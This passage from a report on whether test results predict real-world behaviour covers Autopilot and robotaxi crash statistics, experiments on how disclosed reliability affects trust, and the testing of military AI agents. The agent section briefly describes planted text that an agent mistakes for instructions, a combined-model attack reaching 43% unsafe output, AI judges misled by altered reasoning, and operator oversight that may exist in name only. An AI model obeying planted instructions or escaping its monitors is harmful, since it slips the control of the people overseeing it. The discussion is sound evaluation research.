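In the two groups without an earlier reading, NHTSA counted 18 crashes before Autosteer but no miles, which inflated the earlier crash rate. The 8,881 cars with a gap had driven about 59 million miles between their two readings. If all of those miles came before installation, the earlier rate would be 86 crashes in 123.8 million miles, or 0.69 per million, and the crash rate would have risen 17% after Autosteer. If they all came afterward, the rate would have fallen 51%. Quality Control Systems Corp., Whitfield's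 company, found that most of these miles belonged to cars with very few recorded miles before Autosteer, and concluded that NHTSA had undercounted the earlier miles more than the later ones.

Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, 13% of the total, the crash rate rose 59% after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This does not show that Autosteer caused crashes, because NHTSA's data left out cars that were wrecked before they could receive it, which may make the period before installation look safer than it was. Whitfield's analysis also found, oddly, that cars with more miles were less likely to have crashed, and the company warned that it could not vouch for the data.

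Other differences could have lowered the later rate. The Drive points out that NHTSA did not seem to control for automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, which some of the cars lacked during their early miles. NHTSA could have compared the cars with Teslas of the same age that never had Autopilot, but it did not ask for data on them. So the data cannot show whether Autosteer made crashes more or less common.

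In May 2018, NHTSA had already called the comparison behind the figure "cursory" and said that it had not assessed whether Autosteer worked. It said it had only wanted to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, which might have justified further investigation. If so, the flawed calculation may have removed a reason to keep investigating Autopilot, though it did not clear the system. When Whitfield's analysis appeared, NHTSA said only that it was reviewing the work.

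Tesla told Jalopnik that the analysis had "dismissed" all but 5,714 cars, and that these represented about 0.5% of the miles Teslas had driven by 2019. Whitfield replied that he had accounted for every car and put all the data online. Tesla's statement didn't explain the missing miles, and the later mileage was irrelevant to whether NHTSA's 2017 calculation was sound.

### Tesla's own comparisons

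Tesla also pointed to its own quarterly figures. For the last three months of 2018, Insurance Journal (2019) reports one crash per 2.9 million miles with Autopilot in use, and one per 1.6 million miles in Teslas without it. The type of road could explain this difference, so the figures do not establish that Autopilot nearly halves the risk.

Tesla's manual says that Autosteer is for highways, where cars crash less often per mile than in cities. Suppose that Teslas crash once every 3 million miles on highways and once every million miles elsewhere, whether or not Autopilot is on. If 95% of Autopilot miles and 40% of other miles are on highways, the rates are:

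With Autopilot: (0.95 ÷ 3) + (0.05 ÷ 1) = 0.37 crashes per million miles

Without Autopilot: (0.40 ÷ 3) + (0.60 ÷ 1) = 0.73 crashes per million miles

With the invented percentages, Autopilot seems to halve the crash rate even though it has no effect. This may not be what happened, but Tesla's two figures can't rule it out. Drivers can also turn Autopilot off in heavy rain or confusing traffic, so the most dangerous miles are counted as miles driven without it.

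Tesla now publishes separate figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that also handles city streets. When it launched a web page for these figures in November 2025, it reported about 5 million miles per major collision, compared with about 700,000 for US drivers overall. A major collision is one in which an airbag or similar device deploys. Tesla counts a collision if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, so the total still includes crashes in which the driver took over at the last moment.

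The definitions are clear, but US drivers as a whole differ from Tesla owners and drive older cars on average. The figure also measures the system and its human supervisor together. If the car starts to turn into oncoming traffic and the driver stops it, Tesla still counts those miles as collision-free. A driver who stops watching because of the 5 million figure removes one of the reasons it was so high.

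### Counting driver takeovers

California has long required companies that test self-driving cars to report each year how often the automation disengaged or the test driver took over. Dividing the miles driven by the number of takeovers gives a figure that makes companies easy to rank but is a poor measure of safety.

A company might record 20 takeovers in 100,000 miles of downtown testing, or one every 5,000 miles. If it adds 400,000 quiet suburban miles with 5 takeovers, it can report one takeover every 20,000 miles, which makes the software seem four times better even though it hasn't improved.

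The number also depends on how test drivers behave. A cautious driver takes over early, often when the car would have coped, and a company that wants a better figure can tell its drivers to wait longer, which would make the tests more dangerous. A company trying out difficult new software should expect more takeovers than one repeating familiar routes. Companies have also had room to decide which takeovers were necessary for safety and therefore reportable. The count doesn't measure the performance of a robotaxi service with nobody in the driver's seat to take over.

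*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the crash reports NHTSA has required since 2021 are useful for spotting incidents but cannot by themselves support comparisons, because a company that drives more has more chances to crash. Companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive.

### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, write that the dragging probably injured her further (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). A safety regulator most needed to know about the dragging, because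 Cruise's software caused it, while a human driver had caused the first impact.

Many Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the written report they sent to NHTSA that day left it out. They also showed officials video of the crash without pointing out the dragging. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly.

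California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to fix their software. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. Two months later it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

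Cruise's omission of the dragging did not change its crash count, because the event was one injury crash either way. Even an accurate crash rate would not have revealed the software fault. Regulators needed a truthful description of the crash, and they could check Cruise's description because the car had recorded video.

### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, publishes its driverless mileage and identifies each crash it counts, so outsiders can repeat its calculations. Its *Safety Impact* page covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

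| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo calculates the human crash rates from police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, since a collision between two cars is a crash for both drivers. It gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. For injury crashes, it adds the estimated 32% of these crashes that people never report to the police. Waymo's researchers used the same approach in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed journal article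 on the first 56.7 million miles.

Teoh and colleagues checked the result independently, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Their hardest problem was deciding which crashes to count, because until 2025 companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers usually report only crashes that cause injury or substantial damage, and often don't report even those. The researchers read the companies' written accounts and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police for 25 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes and might have for another 39.

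| Waymo crashes counted | Crashes per million miles | Compared with 4.06 for human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" (64) | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only (25) | 0.5 | 88% lower |

Anyone who compared the raw federal reports with police records would therefore conclude that Waymo's cars were much worse than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues used the middle row, the more cautious of the two fair comparisons.

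Teoh and colleagues relied on accounts written by the companies, and Cruise's case had shown that such accounts can leave out information. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to sort similar reports from several companies. In at least 46% of the crashes for which the federal form named a police agency, the written account didn't mention police. Teoh and colleagues found signs of police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had excluded. If the same share of Waymo's 308 excluded crashes belonged in the count, the total would rise from 64 to about 113, but Waymo's rate would still be 44% below that of human drivers.

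The choice of human benchmark also makes a large difference. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, two and a half times the 1.49 that Teoh and colleagues calculated. Teoh and colleagues covered different years, did not adjust for unreported crashes and did not weight neighborhoods by how much Waymo drove in them. Waymo's own injury crash rate of 0.67 is 55% below even the lower benchmark.

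The two benchmarks differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports only a 35% reduction across all police-reportable crashes. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the city's weaker result.

Newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage over human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found that injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for the latest human-driven models with modern safety features.

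Empty cars have a larger effect, at least on injury figures. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. Jang estimates that, across all companies' driverless cars, empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. Putting fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it is not evidence of better driving. Airbag deployments are a better guide to driving because the other vehicle nearly always has a driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with airbag deployments.

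Teoh and colleagues caution that doing better than human drivers, who include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, does not make a car "safe". Their study also covers too few miles to compare deaths. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so Waymo's record of none in 50 million miles is little evidence that its cars are involved in fewer. The results may not hold on freeways, in snow or for other companies. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Within those limits, several different methods have found a lower crash rate for Waymo, and that finding is much better supported than the Autosteer figure was.

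### What drivers believed

Crash counts don't show what drivers believed or where they got those beliefs, though Tesla's critics often treat crashes as proof that drivers trusted its claims too much. *Developing AI Trust* reports that in early 2022 people trusted Tesla more than any other company to develop autonomous vehicles, and that its cars accounted for 91% of self-driving crashes. It attributes more than 700 crashes to likely overtrust. But Tesla had far more cars with such systems on the road than its competitors, so the 91% is hard to interpret without mileage figures.

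The Florida driver died eight months before NHTSA published its 40% figure, so the figure cannot have influenced him. Walter Huang, who died in California in 2018, could have seen it. Federal investigators found that he had relied too much on Autopilot and was probably distracted by a game on his phone. Yet his family said he had complained that the car steered toward the barrier it later hit. He may have believed the published figure, forgotten the fault, thought an update had fixed it, or become bored, and his behavior fits each of these explanations.

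Months of uneventful driving, advertising or the name "Autopilot" can persuade a driver more than any statistic can. NHTSA acknowledged in 2017 that drivers do not always read the manual, and they are even less likely to read a footnote in an investigation report. To show that a report changed someone's driving, researchers would need to know whether the driver saw it and how similar drivers who had not seen it behaved. Crash records contain neither piece of information, so the better evidence comes from experiments.

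The effect on regulators is easier to trace because they have to explain their decisions. Whitfield's company accused NHTSA of basing a policy of tolerating Autopilot crashes on the 40% Autosteer figure. That is hard to prove, since NHTSA also had other grounds for finding no defect in its 2017 investigation. The agency opened another investigation in 2021, and Tesla recalled about two million cars in 2023 to strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers. Cruise's omission misled officials for a few weeks at most, but no one outside NHTSA and Tesla could check the Autosteer figure for nearly two years, and doing so took a lawsuit.

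## Does telling people how reliable a system is change how they use it?

In most experiments, people follow a system more often when researchers describe it as accurate or well tested. The effect can be very small, though, and it can fade once people see how the system performs. Few experiments measured whether the description also led to better decisions, and none gave a commander or a buyer a full evaluation report.

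### A device for recognizing friendly troops

Canadian defense scientists studied how soldiers might use a rifle-mounted device that identifies friendly troops. The soldier points the rifle at someone, and the device sends a laser signal. If the person is wearing a working transponder, it replies and the device reports a friend. The device gets no reply from an enemy, a civilian, or a friendly soldier whose transponder has failed.

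In *Combat Identification (15au)*, Bryant (2009) summarizes three experiments with simulated versions of the device. In one of them, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether telling people the aid's true reliability would lead them to rely on it appropriately.

They took their standard for what was appropriate from signal detection theory, which distinguishes between sensitivity, or how well people tell friends from enemies, and response bias, or how ready they are to fire. Researchers can calculate the best readiness to fire from the share of enemies among the targets and how serious each kind of mistake is, and then compare it with what people do.

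Suppose that half the people a soldier meets are enemies, half are friends, and a quarter of the friends have dead transponders. Out of 100 people, 50 enemies and 12.5 friends will give no reply:

50 ÷ (50 + 12.5) = 80%

A silent transponder therefore means an enemy four times out of five, or odds of 4 to 1. If killing a friend and sparing an enemy were equally bad, the soldier should fire unless the person's appearance favored "friend" by more than 4 to 1. If killing a friend were ten times as bad, the soldier should fire only if the person's appearance favored "enemy" by more than 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5 to 1. If more transponders fail, the soldier should become more reluctant to fire, and a soldier who doesn't become more reluctant is relying on the device too much.

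Participants had trouble estimating the device's reliability for themselves. Those who thought it reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but beliefs about its reliability did not closely match how much participants relied on it. When the researchers told participants the device's true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate. This is the clearest result in favor of disclosure, although Bryant's summary gives the direction of the effects but not their size.

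A second experiment changed how users activated the device and how it presented its answer. These changes affected how much people trusted the device but generally not how much they relied on it. Researchers who had only measured trust with a questionnaire would have wrongly predicted a change in behavior.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) tested ways to show people a device's reliability while they used it to tell friends from enemies. One design used a graphic that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell, and another showed reliability as a proportion. The researchers also varied whether the reliability and the device's identification appeared together or separately. Participants told friends from enemies better with the dimming graphic, and relied on the device more appropriately when the display combined reliability and identification.

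In that experiment, people saw the reliability figure while deciding whether to fire. Someone who had read it in a report a month earlier would have to remember it and connect it to the target, so the result supports showing reliability on the display more than including it in a report.

### Stated accuracy and experience

Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran a much larger test of the effect of reporting a single headline result. They recruited 1,994 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person predicted whether 40 speed daters would want to see their date again. After each prediction, they saw a model's answer and could change their own.

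Some participants read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large data set, and others read nothing about its accuracy. Each statement was true, because the researchers had built a model to match each figure. But all the models gave the same answers on the 40 cases in the experiment, so if people followed the "95%" model more often, it could only be because of the stated accuracy. Halfway through, everyone learned their own score on the first 20 cases and the model's score, which was always 80%.

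People who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people who read that it was 60% or 70% accurate, or who read no accuracy figure. The table shows how much of the variation between participants the stated accuracy explained.

| Measure | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| How often the final answer matched the model's | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| How often people switched after disagreeing with the model | 6.1% | 1.4% |
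| How much people said they trusted the model | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The stated reliability mattered at first, but differences between individuals mattered far more, and feedback removed most of the stated reliability's effect. The researchers also offered some participants a bonus of 10 cents per correct answer to see whether money would change how they treated the number. They found no significant effect, though a test with such small stakes is weak evidence about life-or-death decisions.

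In a second experiment, with 757 people, the researchers varied the model's performance. When it got all of the first 20 cases right, people told it was 90% accurate still followed it more than those told it was 60% accurate. When it got only 55% right, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, used a wider gap between stated accuracies, 50% and 90%. There, the stated accuracy still affected how much people followed the model after feedback, even when the model had done badly.

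When the model got 16 of 20 cases right, people had reason to keep some faith in the stated accuracy, provided that the test cases resembled the new ones. Twenty cases are weak evidence against a large test, and a model with that score could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 62% to 98%. There was much less reason to trust the stated figure when the model got 11 of 20 right, because a model that was 90% accurate would do that badly less than once in 10,000 attempts. On the whole, participants adjusted in a sensible direction.

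It is harder to tell whether the stated accuracy improved their decisions. In a yes-or-no task, either the person or the model is right whenever they disagree. If the model is right in 80 of 100 cases and the person in 65, the model is right in 15 more of their disagreements than the person is. Anyone who scored below 80% would have done better by always taking the model's answer than by never taking it. So people who read 95% overestimated the model on these cases, but they may still have made better decisions than people who read 60%.

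### "Extensive testing and training"

Many readers of a briefing see no accuracy figure and learn only that a system has been tested. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how such a description affected 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice and could change their answer.

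The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described it either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still undergoing both. Overall, people changed their answers 23% of the time. After accounting for other differences, describing the AI as extensively tested raised that rate by 1.7 percentage points. The effect for a human analyst was almost the same, at 1.6 points.

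With 9,000 participants, even such a small effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but other factors mattered more. Making the aircraft harder to identify raised switching by about 3.5 points when the adviser was an AI. The estimated chance of switching on an AI's advice was 19% for the people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29% for those with some familiarity, and fell to 22% for the most familiar.

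For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets responded more to the description than the civilians did. Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. Civilians switched in 11.7% and 11.4% of cases, a difference that could easily be chance. The study's summary table gives higher overall switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, so the percentages above must have a different denominator. The civilian result does not contradict the earlier finding, because a sample of 702 could easily miss an effect of 1.7 points.

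The cadets also resisted bad advice better. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, where people could check its answer against a guide, the researchers estimate that civilians adopted the wrong answer about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%. These estimates adjust for performance in practice, where cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52%, barely better than guessing. The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI made the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar to everyone.

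Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, meaning closer to what the system's reliability justified. The lower error rate supports this, but the cadets' response to the word "testing" does not. The researchers chose at random whether each piece of advice was right, regardless of how they had described the adviser. The AI described as extensively tested was therefore no more accurate than the one described as unfinished, and cadets gained nothing by listening to it more. Outside the experiment, thorough testing is probably a reason to trust a system more, so responding this way may help the cadets, but this experiment could not show that.

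The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is probably too high and would overstate their distrust. Its counts of 1,592 civilian trials and 516 cadet trials are close to the totals expected if it had included every easier round with AI advice (702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 for the civilians and 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 for the cadets). So the researchers seem to have counted people as rejecting correct advice even when it matched their first answer and they had nothing to change.

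### Warnings that change opinions more than behavior

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings about sycophantic AI systems, which agree with their users too readily. The researchers divided 2,610 people into four groups. One saw no label, another a label stating only that the system was AI, the third a warning that it was sycophantic, and the fourth a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy.

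The plain AI label made no detectable difference. Both warnings lowered people's trust in the system's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and their trust in its morals by 0.16 to 0.18. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. People also said they were somewhat less likely to use the system again. But the warnings had little effect on how much its advice swayed them, and did not make them feel less understood by it.

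Opinion and behavior also differed in the West Point data. Cadets and civilians reported similar trust in AI, averaging 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but cadets adopted the AI's wrong answers less than half as often. A tester who asked only how much people trusted AI would have missed this difference.

| Experiment | Stated trust | Behavior | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the combat device's reliability | More appropriate | More appropriate reliance | Closer to the calculated best readiness to fire |
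| Stating a higher model accuracy | Rose | People followed the model more | Unclear |
| Describing an AI as extensively tested (nine countries) | Not measured separately for each description | 1.7 points more switching | Could not improve, because accuracy did not depend on the description |
| Warning that an AI is sycophantic | Fell slightly | Little change in the advice's influence | Little sign of improvement |

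Yin and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found no evidence that showing people a model's inner workings made them more willing to follow its predictions, though it did affect how well they noticed its mistakes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier work on accuracy figures, uncertainty statements and explanations, and concludes that getting people to rely on AI appropriately remains difficult.

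### Why disclosure can fail

People who read a report on a system may focus on the wrong part of it. Yin and colleagues cite an experiment by Kennedy and colleagues, who asked people to choose between pairs of models for predicting whether offenders would commit another crime. Participants paid most attention to the amount of training data, who had made the algorithm, and its stated accuracy. They less often considered whether the training data was relevant. A buyer with the same habits who needed a drone for an Arctic brigade would prefer one that scored 95% in the desert to one that scored 85% in the snow.

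A disclosed figure can also be right in one place and wrong in another, because people tend to ignore base rates. In the earlier example of the rifle-mounted device, silence meant an enemy 80% of the time. If only one person in ten is an enemy, 10 enemies and 22.5 friends out of every 100 people will give no reply:

10 ÷ (10 + 22.5) = 31%

The transponders fail no more often than before, but a soldier who remembers the 80% will now be much too ready to fire. Participants in the Canadian experiments were told the reliability that applied to the targets in front of them. A report written before a war cannot give soldiers that information unless it also explains how to adjust the figure.

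Expectations can shift behavior without making it more accurate. Bryant describes another experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether the people they met were hostile. Before some patrols, they read a short text telling them to expect a threat. On those patrols, they reported more people as hostile but were not significantly better at recognizing actual enemies, and there was weak evidence that they mistook more friendly or neutral people for enemies. The text described the enemy, not a machine, but a briefing that calls a system "proven" might affect its users similarly.

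A true report of high accuracy may encourage people to stop checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more overreliance errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Checking less can be reasonable, since checking takes time and an accurate system rarely needs it, but the few errors the system makes are then more likely to go unnoticed.

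The existence of a report reassures some readers, whatever it contains. According to *Developing AI Trust*, many ways of explaining AI assume that users will weigh each explanation critically, but users tend to form a quick general judgment about whether to trust the system. Unless they are highly motivated to examine the content, even a pretense of openness can raise their trust. The article also warns that explanations can add to operators' workload, confuse them, and make them distrust a system that deserves their trust.

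None of these reasons supports withholding test results. People in the Canadian experiment could not work out the device's reliability on their own, and telling them what it was helped.

### The US Army's trust study

Most of these participants were civilians looking at a screen. For *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), US Army researchers Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues collected data at six events from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, who used or observed armed drones, armed four-legged robots and AI planning software.

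| Event | Soldiers | Main data |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop war game | 13 | Questionnaires and recorded group discussions |
| Drone demonstrations | 10 | Questionnaires after each of four demonstrations |
| Computer simulation | 26 | Performance, reliance on the weapons, questionnaires and a discussion |
| Mock battles over three weeks | 18 | Questionnaires before and after training and missions, plus audio and video |
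| Exercise connecting new equipment | 23 | Questionnaires before and after training and after the exercise |
| Live firing | 24 | Questionnaires before training, after training and after use |

The questionnaires covered topics that general trust surveys leave out, such as whether a soldier would prefer the AI or a "battle buddy" to provide covering fire. But the soldiers' answers did not group together as they should in a measure of trust. Some items were confusing or combined two questions. The researchers concluded that this version might not clearly measure trust and planned to improve it.

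Researchers spent a month with the troops and fitted operators with body cameras and audio recorders. The recordings captured what soldiers did and said while planning missions, operating the weapons and discussing the results. Such footage might show an operator abandoning a drone that they later rate highly on a form. But it is slow to analyze, and the researchers had not finished analyzing it when they published the paper.

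The simulation measured how much soldiers relied on the weapons under controlled conditions. It used the same terrain as the war game and included mistakes that soldiers and machines had made in earlier events. One aim was to see how trust changed with the machine's level of autonomy, but the paper does not report an answer.

In the live-fire event, the researchers assigned 18 soldiers to three groups whose drones performed with different levels of success. The comparison could have shown how experiencing a system's reliability affects trust in it, but the event ended when all three drones broke. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators completed a round of practice.

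The Army's study provides better ways to observe soldiers' trust, but it does not show whether test reports affect that trust. The researchers did not give different groups of soldiers different accounts of a weapon's reliability. Soldiers at the drone demonstrations heard explanations of the failures, but there was no comparison group that did not.

### Readers nobody has tested

Participants in these experiments typically spend a short time on a simple task. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey, in which they read one sentence about testing and made ten decisions. Patriot crews in 2003 had learned to trust their system through military training, which reading one sentence on a screen poorly reproduces.

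Results from civilians may not apply to soldiers. In *Leading the Convoy*, military and civilian participants experienced the same simulated situation differently and made different decisions. Even the cadets are a narrow group, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with sergeants and other noncommissioned officers, other branches of the military, and mid- and late-career officers.

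A commander might rely on a stated figure for longer than the people in the speed-dating experiment did. Those participants received feedback after 20 cases, and most of the figure's effect then disappeared. An air defense commander may never see 20 real engagements, and so has little experience to help correct a misleading report. But a commander can question the testers, consult other officers and ask for the data, which the participants could not do.

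These experiments apply even less to buyers, who read about systems they will never operate, take months to decide, and weigh the results against cost and politics. The best evidence about buyers comes from cases such as the Sergeant York and from GAO's interviews with Army decision-makers, but this evidence cannot separate the effect of a report from that of everything else the officials knew.

Even for ordinary users, there has been little evidence on written reports. In 2020, *Misplaced Trust* discussed proposals such as the model card, a short document that sets out an AI model's intended use, test results and limits. It noted that nobody had yet shown conclusively whether information about a model and its performance was useful, or to whom. The later experiments described here tested single sentences and labels, not whole documents.

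Researchers could test how reports affect commanders and buyers by randomly assigning officers or purchasing officials different versions of the same long report and comparing their decisions. No published study appears to have done this.

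## Can a test report predict how an AI agent will behave in use?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and carrying them out with tools such as databases and web browsers. Test results can support predictions about how an agent will behave on a stated task for a limited time. Broader predictions are much less reliable because an agent can change after its tests, its score can depend heavily on how testers set it up, and it may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

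### Why a report on an agent ages

Many agents keep a memory. An agent that helps a headquarters plan supply convoys might note that a certain bridge is unreliable and still be sending trucks around it weeks later. The note affects what the agent does, but the testers never saw it, and nobody has changed the software.

Agents also choose what to read. Testers can decide which databases an agent may search, but not which records it will retrieve. A retrieved record may contain a sentence that the agent mistakes for an instruction, and an enemy can plant such sentences.

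Some agents hand parts of a job to other agents in ordinary language, so the receiving agent works from what another agent wrote instead of the inputs its testers supplied. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, although each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. Testers who examined each model separately would have missed the danger. The attacker combined the models on purpose, so the 43% is not an estimate for a military system.

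An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any single step can still often fail a long task. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes 50 steps without a mistake in about 61% of attempts (0.99⁵⁰). In practice the steps are not independent, because an early mistake can cause more mistakes later, or the agent may notice it and recover. Testers therefore have to run the whole task many times instead of calculating its reliability from the success rate of a single step.

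### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

Richard and colleagues examined whether established military testing can cope with AI agents. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and then identified eight assumptions about the system that the methods rely on. They argue that agents weaken all eight.

| What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
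|---|---|
| They can sort possible behavior into classes and test an example of each | The agent puts together new actions as it works |
| They know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses its own sources |
| The connected tools and systems stay the same | The agent can gain tools and helper agents after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of stable behavior | Each step affects the next, and memory can carry over between trials |
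| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Memory changes the agent's behavior without a declared change |
| The system's goal stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents that each work well can produce plans that contradict one another |
| A human operator can step in | The agent may act too fast, or too unpredictably, for the operator to follow |

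Their example for the first row is an agent that recommends where to send military units. It proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both under "unit transfers" and test only one, perhaps the harmless one.

Richard and colleagues ran no tests. They reasoned from published descriptions of agents and testing methods, supplemented by about a dozen interviews. Classified programs may already have solved some of these problems. The inability to freeze an agent's memory does not by itself rule out relying on past tests, since armies cannot freeze a staff officer's memory either and still rely on exams the officer passed years ago. But armies have long experience of how exam results relate to an officer's later work, and little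 such experience with agents. Richard and colleagues also warn that agents built on the same model can all fail for the same reason at once, which is less likely with a group of officers.

### An agent that keeps a map at sea

In one of the study's five scenarios, an agent maintains the map that a group of warships uses to track its surroundings. The agent combines data from ships' radar, surveillance aircraft, submarines' acoustic sensors and allied reports. When it judges that the map has a gap, it requests more data from particular ships or aircraft.

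Testers might run the agent once in normal conditions and once with the radar jammed, and find that it relies on the submarines instead in the jammed run. If the map is worse in that run, they cannot easily tell whether the jamming or the agent's choice of sources is responsible. The agent also fills only the gaps it notices, so the map's completeness depends partly on the judgment the testers are trying to measure.

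Suppose the agent passes anyway and goes to sea. One evening it detects an unidentified vessel on a route that fishing boats use, and infers that the vessel is a fishing boat. At midnight a new officer takes over the watch and sees a map on which the inference looks just like an observation. The agent also keeps the inference in its memory and may stop asking for data on that vessel.

A month later the agent has accumulated many such inferences. Its version number is the same, so under current practice nothing prompts a new test, and the report on file describes an agent with none of these memories. Wiping its memory at every change of watch would make it more like the agent that was tested, but the navy wanted the agent partly because it carries information from one watch to the next.

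Richard and colleagues discuss some partial remedies. The agent could record where each item came from, so that the officer can tell a radar contact from a guess. Engineers could also keep a frozen copy of the agent as tested, feed it a sample of the live data, and compare its output with that of the agent at sea. A large difference would show that the agent's behavior had changed, though not whether it had become worse. If somebody discovers that the fishing boat is really laying mines, the agent has to pass the correction on to every conclusion and every other agent that relied on the mistake, which current agents often struggle to do.

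### Which narrower claims remain

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published evidence cannot support a broad claim such as "the agent is reliable". They think testers could support narrower claims once the methods mature. For the agent at sea, these might be:

- The agent can maintain the map on stated kinds of patrol. Makers of self-driving cars already list the roads, speeds and weather their cars can handle. A navy would find such a list harder to write, because an enemy will try to create conditions that are not on it.
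- Evaluators can recognize a bad course of action even when the final result looks fine. The agent might produce a correct map, for instance, by signaling a submarine that should have stayed silent.
- Separate software blocks certain actions before the agent can carry them out. This works for a precise rule, such as requiring permission before any message to a submarine, but not for an instruction as vague as "support the commander's intent".
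- The agent's results vary from run to run only within a stated range.

Recognizing a bad course of action requires reviewing long records of what the agent did. Testers can give this job to another AI model, but Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark in which no AI judge did well on every type of task. In another study, researchers changed an agent's written reasoning but not its actions, and the judges' false-positive rates rose by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues recommend using AI judges more to explore results and decide what people should look at first than to certify a system.

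Some of the evidence about how an AI agent will behave in use can come only from watching it in service. Officials therefore have to keep renewing the decision to field it, and the evidence behind that decision needs an expiry date.

Richard and colleagues did not assess whether people can supervise these agents. That would require experiments with human operators, which their 240 practices did not cover, and a stable measure of the agent's performance for judging the operators' reliance on it. They warn report writers that operators approve more of an agent's recommendations when the agent improves, but also when approving becomes a habit. An approval rate of 99% could therefore mean that the agent is excellent or that the operators are inattentive. The Pentagon promised both testing and oversight for its Agent Network, and Richard and colleagues think the promise of oversight currently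 rests on having an operator present, with no evidence that the operator really controls anything.

### One correct answer or consistent answers

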